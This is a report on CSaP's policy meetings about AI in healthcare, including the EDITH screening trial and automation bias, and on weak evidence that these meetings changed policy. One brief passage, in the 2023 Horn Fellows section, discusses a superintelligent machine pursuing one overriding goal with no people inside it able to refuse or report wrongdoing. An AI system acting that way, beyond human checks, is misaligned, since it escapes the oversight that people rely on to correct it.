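Suppose, for illustration, that a radiologist and an AI each miss one cancer in ten. If they judge separately and their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss only one cancer in a hundred. If the radiologist simply agrees with the AI, the pair misses one in ten, no better than the AI alone, though the hospital is still paying for a second reader. In practice, two independent readers miss more than one in a hundred because some tumours are hard for anyone to see, but copying the AI still loses most of the benefit of a second reading.

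In one of EDITH's two AI methods, the AI reads second, after the expert has reached a view. In the other, it reads first, so the expert can see its result before deciding, and if the score is low, no second expert reads the image. A tired reader may well give such an image less attention. The researchers plan to measure readers' behaviour, including how long they spend on the task and how many images they read in a batch, so the trial may reveal whether this happens. Training should help, but having the human read first looks more dependable because it doesn't rely on tired readers remembering their training.

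### Trust, access and staff

Participants worried that patients would lose trust in their doctors if they felt like test subjects. They asked whether AI would have to outperform clinicians before the public accepted it. Clinicians lacked practical guidance on what to tell a patient when the software could not give a definite answer.

EDITH will test this, because women are in the trial unless they opt out. They learn about it through a link in their screening invitation, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). Even a woman who has used the national opt-out to keep her health records out of research may have her images read with AI unless she objects separately, though the researchers will not collect her data. There is a good scientific reason to include women by default, because a trial of volunteers would leave out many people who distrust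 AI or never read the letter, and its results might not apply to them. But some women will discover afterwards that they were in a trial, which is what the participants feared.

Participants were also concerned about unequal access. A tool that works in Cambridge may not work in a hospital with older computers, so they wanted developers to validate their tools in both settings. They added that AI can't help people who never come for screening, and that reaching them takes community networks and local champions. EDITH's researchers will check whether accuracy varies with age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status.

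Participants said that some hospital workers do not use email and many are tired of new systems. They also mentioned strong hierarchies and a shortage of people with the technical skills to run the tools. Hospitals have adopted single digital patient records unevenly, which limits any software that needs the whole record.

Researchers wanted more help designing trials that would satisfy regulators. Participants also asked how health economists could weigh benefits, such as procedures avoided, against harms, such as unnecessary preventive treatment. Nobody seemed to know how much it costs to maintain an AI system and monitor it for years. Without that figure, a hospital can't tell whether a tool that saves two hours per patient also saves money.

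### Boring uses first

The workshop's first conclusion was that the NHS should prioritise "boring but high-value" uses, such as reducing missed appointments and automating simple tasks. Algorithms can already predict which patients are likely to miss an appointment, so staff can contact them. Participants thought the greatest productivity gains would come from cheap, low-tech ways of reducing paperwork. They also favoured using AI to sort diagnostic cases quickly by urgency.

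This is sensible advice. If an algorithm wrongly predicts that someone will miss an appointment, the usual result is an unnecessary phone call, whereas a mistake about a tumour can kill the patient. Staff also find out within weeks whether attendance has improved, while EDITH will take years to produce results. But administrative software can also cause clinical mistakes, such as when an AI notetaker leaves an allergy out of a patient's record.

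The NHS has since moved in this direction. In July 2026 it set out a technology plan with £10 billion of government funding over three years, including an AI triage tool and an AI notetaking tool. It expects £41 billion in benefits over a decade, according to Global Government Forum's *UK National Health Service to use AI for faster care delivery*. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* reports that 29% fewer people queued on the phone in an early trial of the triage tool at a GP practice in Sussex, but results from one practice are weak evidence for a national forecast. Two months before the plan, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, had warned that claims about AI and public sector productivity needed more robust evidence (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*).

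Groom wrote that the government expected to publish the separate AI in health strategy in autumn 2025, but it is unclear whether it did. That October, ministers told Parliament that they had set up a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare. The commission was to advise the medicines and devices regulator on a new framework, due in 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

### The Horn Fellows' day, 2023

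Two years before the cancer workshop, CSaP's Horn Fellows spent a day at Jesus College on AI in health and science. McAlary and Price reported it in July 2023. Adrian Boyle, president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, thought AI could improve the reading of medical images and give patients more control. But he warned about fragmented computer systems, privacy, and tools that don't meet a real need. He wanted clinicians to help design the tools, as the cancer workshop's participants later did.

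Boyle also raised overdiagnosis, the finding of disease that would never have harmed the patient. This is a problem for the kidney proposal because if AI makes it cheap to scan many more people, doctors will find more small tumours, and some patients will have surgery they did not need. Counting the tumours found is therefore not enough to show that screening has helped.

Cecilia Mascolo, a Cambridge computer scientist, described her research on detecting respiratory illnesses such as COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, breathing and voices. She also studies wearable devices such as smartwatches. These can be less accurate than medical equipment, but the amount of data they collect over time may make up for that. Such recordings reduce privacy because they track the person as well as the disease.

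The scientists were more enthusiastic. Richard Durbin, a geneticist, talked about projects to sequence the genomes of all species and complained that the government's life sciences strategy largely overlooked genomics. Chris Pickard, who searches for better battery materials and superconductors, said researchers had tried machine learning in the mid-1990s and found it slower than ordinary physics calculations. It now makes his calculations far faster. Later that year, Steve Young told the Dowling Fellows a similar story about speech recognition.

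Guy Emerson, who studies language and computing, argued that developers who don't settle on a goal at the start can end up with a system that does nothing well. He wanted users to have a clear way to judge whether a system did what they needed. That advice suits government departments, which could otherwise buy a chatbot before deciding what to use it for.

John Naughton, an emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology, asked what would happen if people succeeded in building superintelligent machines. He thought corporations offered an answer, because they too pursue one overriding goal, control great wealth and outlive the people in them. He said democracies should never tolerate unaccountable power. His comparison explains how something can do harm without malice, but it may understate the danger. People in a corporation can refuse an order or report a crime, and a machine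 with the same goal would have no such people inside it.

### The ethics roundtable, 2025

On 10 March 2025, CSaP and the Maxwell Centre, which connects Cambridge scientists with industry, held a roundtable on ethical principles for AI in healthcare and the life sciences. The roundtable was prompted by a visit to Cambridge by Reggie Townsend, vice president of data ethics at SAS, which sells data-analysis and AI software. Neubacher (2025), in *What ethical principles should guide AI development in life sciences and healthcare?*, named Townsend but none of the researchers.

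One participant described data as society's digital history, with all its inequalities. He wanted developers to collect data that represented everyone better, so that AI would not just reproduce those inequalities. Others discussed giving AI models short labels, like the nutrition labels on food, to explain how they work. Someone suggested banning generative AI from healthcare while allowing it in less risky industries. Such a ban would be too blunt, because it would cover both the synthetic scans discussed at the cancer workshop and a program that drafts appointment letters, where a mistake is far less dangerous.

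The roundtable also considered who should prove that a medical AI is safe. Outsiders can't easily rebuild a company's model to check it, so one proposal was for firms to govern themselves and carry the burden of proof. Firms might then have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a product, which would resemble the approval of medicines. Without this check, patients would have to trust the seller. The check matters even more because a vendor's visit had prompted the meeting, though nothing in Neubacher's report suggests that the proposal came from Townsend.

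The meeting ended in a debate about whether to allow tools that work but reflect inequality and may make it worse. Asking what care each group would get without the tool might have helped. If a cancer detector works better for one ethnic group than another but improves on existing care for both, banning it would harm both groups. But a good average result would not justify making care worse for one of them.

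### Algorithms in government

CSaP published much less about automation elsewhere in government. It held a workshop for the government's study of future mobility on 22 February 2017, but the event page, CSaP's *Future of mobility* (2017), gives only the aims and some participants. The aims were mainly about social and demographic trends and people's attitudes to travel, alongside emerging technologies. They do not mention driverless vehicles or personal data, and there is no published account of whether participants discussed either. Officials discussed data that September at a separate meeting for the same study. The Government Office for Science's *Data for Transport Roundtable* (2017) reports that some local authorities were unprepared to use the growing amount of transport data.

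A week after the mobility workshop, CSaP held a one-day workshop on the future of the internet. The description in CSaP's *Past Policy Workshops* lists an "Internet of AIs", drones, and "truth, lies and mixed realities" as planned topics, but gives no findings.

In a public lecture in June 2017, Geoff Mulgan proposed helping institutions keep up with machines by combining machines and human specialists in what he called assemblies, according to CSaP's *Dr S T Lee Public Policy Lecture 2017* (2017). An assembly would observe a problem, analyse it, act and learn from the results. A city might use one to deal with air pollution. Mulgan admitted that assemblies lacked a good theory, skilled staff and a way to pay for them.

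Mulgan also wanted a "machine intelligence commission" to study where the technology was going, reduce its risks and involve the public. He expected that, without something like it, crises and scandals would hold back progress. The 2025 healthcare commission has a narrower job, limited to one sector, and there is no sign that it came from his lecture. Mulgan argued that existing ways of organising data were unlikely to remain sustainable or legitimate.

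There is almost no record of the workshop on public sector productivity. CSaP describes it in one undated sentence as a discussion of how to improve efficiency and productivity, and doesn't mention AI. Cambridge's Bennett Institute for Public Policy ran several workshops with Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton on the opportunities and barriers for AI in public services, according to Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam (2025), but those were not CSaP meetings.

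## Is there evidence that the meetings changed policy?

There is good evidence that CSaP's meetings give people new contacts, and some evidence that they improve people's understanding of a subject. There is much less evidence that they led officials to decide anything differently, and almost none for decisions about AI.

### New contacts

CSER's Huw Price described the clearest case involving extreme risks in an account published by CSaP. In 2014 CSER wanted to build links with policymakers and research networks across the European Union. Through a meeting with Kenan Poleo, a Policy Fellow, it won the support of the Foreign Office's Science and Innovation Network, which promotes scientific collaboration abroad. Price called this support vital.

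The network took part in CSER's Berlin workshop on extreme technological risks and invited CSER's academics and several other attendees to a Foreign Office event on managing risk in biotechnology. Foreign Office staff explained British and German policy on science and risk, and helped CSER work with the German government.

CSER planned for ten of its academics and advisers to speak in Berlin, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, alongside experts from German bodies such as the Max Planck Society. The topics included AI, biotechnology, research on pathogens, and how to analyse risks that are improbable but very damaging. On its page about the workshop, CSER thanked the German Federal Foreign Office for helping to organise and fund it, but did not thank CSaP. It also thanked Paul Crowley, a cryptographer who paid for its academics' flights and accommodation,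 and said the workshop could not have happened without him.

CSaP's introduction was therefore one of several things that helped. CSER might have managed without it, since the Foreign Office had about 90 science officers around the world and CSER's founders included the Astronomer Royal. Price's account is still good evidence that the contact was useful, because it is specific and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It is not evidence that policy changed, because the help went from an official to researchers and Price named no British or German decision that came out of either event.

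A later survey gives some idea of how often contacts last. Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE), a programme at five English universities including Cambridge, offered fellowships much like CSaP's. According to CAPE's *Policy Engagement Project Coordinator at University of Cambridge* (2021), a coordinator based at CSaP was to run 20 fellowships a year. In the end, 43 policy professionals met nearly 400 academics. McAlary's *Quid pro quo?* reported on the 50 academics, about one in eight, who answered a survey. Half of them were at Cambridge. Of the 50, 78% said they had enlarged their networks, but just over half had done nothing further after the meeting. Some complained that the Fellow asked all the questions and they learned little in return. Academics who had enjoyed their meetings were probably more likely to answer the survey.

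### Better understanding

In a survey of CSaP's Fellows included in its 2017 annual report, at least 89% said they had improved their network of contacts, and at least 89% said they had gained fresh perspectives on their work. Chris Wormald, then permanent secretary at the Department of Health and Social Care, valued the chance to get out of his "departmental silo" and often found the sessions furthest from his job the most interesting, according to CSaP's *Sir Chris Wormald* (2019). Ed Humpherson of the UK Statistics Authority wrote in the 2017 report that he had become much more likely to ask his teams whether they knew the latest thinking on a problem.

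These accounts are believable, but a fresh perspective can be wrong. The Dowling Fellows, for instance, may have adopted Steve Young's view of general AI. The survey shows that Fellows felt better informed, but nobody appears to have tested what officials knew about AI before and after a CSaP meeting.

### Changed decisions

Cleevely's figure of a third of Fellows matches the same survey, in which 33% reported direct impacts on policymaking. CSaP published the figure without saying how many Fellows answered, what share of those asked did, or what counted as a direct impact. All the survey's percentages would fit a sample of nine people, three of whom reported an impact, but they would also fit a sample of 300. If nine Fellows chosen at random had answered, the true share could be from about 7% to 70%.

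CSaP also said that discussions between transport officials and Cambridge researchers had influenced the government's first statutory cycling and walking strategy. The task was to find ways of doubling cycling by 2025, so the officials seem to have already had their goal, and the researchers could have helped only with how to reach it. In another of CSaP's examples, Emily Miles of Defra said that a CSaP workshop on civil society had influenced a think piece on environmental volunteering, which is a real but small effect.

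*Centre for Science and Policy* (Musa and Burgess, 2019) describes the most detailed search for effects. CSaP and the university's research office commissioned the two Cambridge researchers to do the work. CSaP's staff went through more than eight years of interviews and surveys and found about 20 pairs of Fellows and academics whose meetings had led to something. Some people declined to take part because they could remember no result or because their plans had come to nothing. Musa and Burgess interviewed ten Fellows and eight academics, out of 360 Fellows and more than 1,600 academics and other experts in the programme. This is a reasonable way to find out what the fellowship can do at its best, but it can't show what usually happens.

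Some of the cases are impressive. Alexander Churchill of the Ministry of Defence met Mike Gregory, who studied how to predict technological development. The two then produced a report, under a research contract, that fed into the government's 2015 defence review. Dudley Hewlett, who later spoke on CSaP's extreme risks panel, met the statistician David Spiegelhalter in 2017, and their discussions informed the response to the Salisbury poisoning. The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft and the Fellow Zeynep Engin started a conference on data and policy that now attracts over 300 people.

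But "fed into" could mean anything from supplying the main argument to supplying a footnote. Musa and Burgess acknowledged that they could not link the exchanges to specific policies, and that some of the pairs had worked together before the fellowship. Stephen Elderkin of Highways England told them it was difficult to point to exactly what had changed. He had discussed with a researcher whether a central system could control road vehicles the way controllers manage air traffic. The conversation may have been useful, but it reinforced a view he already held, that total central control was impractical.

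None of the cases concerns catastrophic risk from AI. CSaP's reports on its AI meetings contain few claims of influence. The stated results of the 2019 Cabinet Office roundtable, for example, were better understanding and ideas for later discussions.

### What CSER takes credit for

The Research Excellence Framework, the UK's assessment of university research, rewards universities for effects outside academia. For the 2021 assessment, Cambridge submitted a case study of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), covering effects from 2014 onwards. The case study does not mention CSaP or the Berlin workshop.

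Cambridge instead gave most prominence to work in Parliament. A 2018 paper, co-written by CSER affiliate Natalie Jones, recommended an all-party parliamentary group on future generations. CSER's researchers then set one up with MPs and peers and hosted its secretariat for the first year. They also advised on a draft Future Generations Bill led by Lord Bird, who confirmed that the draft would not exist without CSER. Cambridge also claimed significant influence on the European Commission's white paper on AI, through two written submissions and discussions with the Commission's expert group.

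It also credited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that CSER wrote with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report encouraged AI researchers to consider the risks before publishing their results. In early 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results, and Cambridge presented the delay as following CSER's recommendation.

Cambridge wrote the case study to win credit, so these claims also need some caution. A draft bill is not a law, and OpenAI could have had its own reasons for delay. But the parliamentary claim is much easier to check than anything in the records of CSaP's AI meetings, because there is a published recommendation, the group it called for, and testimony from people who took part.

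CSaP's absence doesn't prove that it made no difference, because the section on impact had a suggested limit of 750 words and the assessment gives credit for research rather than introductions. Still, Cambridge had good reason to use a strong example if it had one. It had commissioned Musa and Burgess partly to find material for this assessment, and none of the academics they interviewed came from CSER or CFI.

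### Why it is hard to tell

To credit a meeting with a change in policy, one would have to know what the officials who attended would have done without it. If an official who heard Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2015 later supported safety tests for AI models, that official would also have read the news, met companies and seen what ChatGPT could do in the years between. The same problem arises with the cancer workshop. The NHS has since invested in the kind of simple tools that participants recommended, but many other people were recommending them too.

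The way CSaP works makes any influence on policy harder to trace, because outsiders can't look for an argument in a later policy if they don't know who heard it. Most of the evidence comes from participants, who may overrate something they enjoyed or persuaded their employer to pay for. CSaP depends partly on fellowship fees, so it has a reason to publicise successes in its reports.

There is also no comparison group. Comparing Fellows with other officials would be misleading, because people who apply for a fellowship are probably already more interested in research. A fairer test would randomly assign equally strong applicants to start this year or next. With 36 places a year, it would take several years to detect anything but a large effect. A cheaper option would use the questions that Fellows already submit. Someone outside CSaP could ask each Fellow at the start what they expected to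 decide, ask again a year after the visits, and check the answers against departmental documents. This would not show what caused a change, but it would be much better than asking people afterwards whether they had benefited.

### What outside studies found

Few organisations have evaluated their efforts to connect research with policy. Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, searched the websites and documents of research funders, universities, government bodies and others, mainly in the UK. They found 1,923 activities at 513 organisations, from newsletters to secondments, but evaluations of only about 6% of them. They called this a "rudderless mass of activity" and warned that it could waste time and use up people's goodwill. With so few evaluations, little is known about whether such schemes work.

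Evidence is also scarce for fellowships. Buckley and Oliver (2024), in *Policy to research policy fellowship programmes*, looked at 24 programmes in the UK, Europe and North America that bring officials to researchers. The programmes cost roughly £5,000 per Fellow, but only five could supply an evaluation. Buckley and Oliver recommended studying Fellows before and after the programme, ideally with a long follow-up. Nicola Buckley reported this lack of evidence even though she runs CSaP's fellowships and has an interest in showing that they work.

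The study closest to CSaP's own work is *The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England* (Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver, 2025), an independent evaluation of the programme. The researchers interviewed 129 people, observed 32 activities and received 42 survey replies, a response rate of 27%. Most respondents reported new skills, better relationships or a changed understanding of an issue, and 41% said their involvement had informed the content or direction of a decision or policy. But the researchers found no evidence of an effect on policy. Interviewees described the influence they hoped to have but gave no specific examples.

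That is a good reason to be wary of CSaP's 33%. Many people say yes when a survey asks whether they influenced policy, but their claims can weaken when an interviewer asks for details. CAPE is an imperfect guide to CSaP, though. Only ten of the interviewees were officials visiting universities, and the rest had taken part in other activities, such as training and joint research. The evaluation also ended in the programme's final year, so it may have missed effects that took longer to appear.

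Placing academics in government may produce effects that are easier to trace. In *Understanding the dynamics of research policy fellowships*, Benson-Egglenton and Flinders (2025) studied an Economic and Social Research Council scheme that placed academics there for six to twelve months. They interviewed 18 academics and 11 of their hosts. One academic ran workshops and wrote a report that policy teams then used, and others' work was cited in Parliament in support of policy change. Most effects were indirect, and official secrecy limited what people could claim. One academic withdrew from the evaluation because her department would allow only a written response that it had approved. Officials also changed jobs so often that academics had to keep explaining why they were there. The scheme cost just over £2.5 million for 24 places, or around £100,000 each, about twenty times the cost of a fellowship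 like CSaP's. UKRI, the national research funder, again found the clearest gains in relationships and understanding in its 2026 evaluation of the successor scheme, and called for improvements in longer-term impact.

### Objections to closed meetings

If the meetings do influence policy, the choice of experts matters, and one worry is that they share a narrow range of views. CAPE's evaluators found that the people who benefited most already had experience of working with government. One member of staff told them that when time was short, organisers went to people they had already seen perform well with officials. CSaP responds that it looks widely for experts. According to *Policy Fellowships Programme* (Buckley and Sausman, 2017), staff invite 50 or more people from many disciplines to meet a Fellow, including people from local companies and civil society, and 25 to 30 accept.

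This is a good answer for the one-to-one programme, though people who distrust government may be less likely to accept. It works less well for group meetings. In 2023, for example, William Tunstall-Pedoe and Young gave opposing views of language models to different groups of Fellows, so an official who attended only one session would not have heard the other side. Both men could have spoken at the same session at no extra cost.

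Another objection is that the public can't scrutinise closed meetings. People can't challenge a bad argument they never hear, or notice that an adviser has a financial interest. The usual defence is that officials need somewhere to test half-formed ideas. An official who asked in public whether to license AI models could find the idea reported as government policy the next day. One official told CAPE's evaluators that research findings can make life difficult for people balancing political and economic demands, and that discussing them requires a relationship of trust.

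The defence justifies keeping only people's remarks private. CSaP published the speakers, expected guests and questions for its March 2023 roundtable on AI, and there is no sign that this did harm. It could do the same for most workshops and add the speakers' financial interests. Readers could then see whose views were missing without learning who said what.

A more specific concern is that business Fellows may have a commercial interest in the policies they discuss. CSaP elected Brittany Smith of DeepMind, a leading AI developer, as a Policy Fellow, which gave her introductions to researchers and a place in a network of officials. CSaP requires business Fellows to ask about public policy rather than commercial interests, but this rule is hard to apply to an AI company because the two overlap. Guy Cohen, a Fellow whose employer, Privitar, sold privacy software, wrote in the 2017 report that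 his field needed standards that would help such software spread, and he may well have been right.

Excluding companies would be a mistake, since they know things about their systems that nobody else does. Craig Davies, a Fellow from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, wanted CSaP to involve more people from industry because companies' decisions matter as much as the government's. There is no evidence that DeepMind gained improper influence through the fellowship. But outsiders could not easily tell if it had, so CSaP should at least publish which officials its company Fellows meet.

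### Asking the public

Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, has tried a more open approach. In November 2025, it and the consultancy Hopkins Van Mil brought together 95 Cambridgeshire residents to discuss their hopes and concerns about AI in local government. ai@cam's *Policy Lab* lists an interim report from that December and a full report after a second round of discussions. The Policy Lab also brings researchers and policymakers together and has published a brief on whether the UK can influence the AI systems its economy and security depend on.

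According to ai@cam's *Annual Report 2025-26*, staff drew on the residents' views when setting the criteria for choosing research projects with local councils. They then funded six projects at £25,000 each. One uses cameras on refuse lorries to spot fly-tipping, and another is designing rules for AI systems that give early warning when vulnerable tenants need help.

What happened here is much easier to follow than what happens at a CSaP workshop, because ai@cam published what the residents said and named a decision that it affected. But the decision was ai@cam's own and involved £150,000, whereas CSaP's guests hope to influence ministers. The annual report also doesn't specify which criteria the residents changed, or whether different projects would have won without them. Such a dialogue couldn't replace expert advice on extreme risks, and some of that advice has to be discussed in private.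 Residents can say what safeguards they want before a council uses AI on their housing records, but they can't be expected to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. CSaP could still follow ai@cam in publishing what participants concluded and then reporting what somebody did about it.
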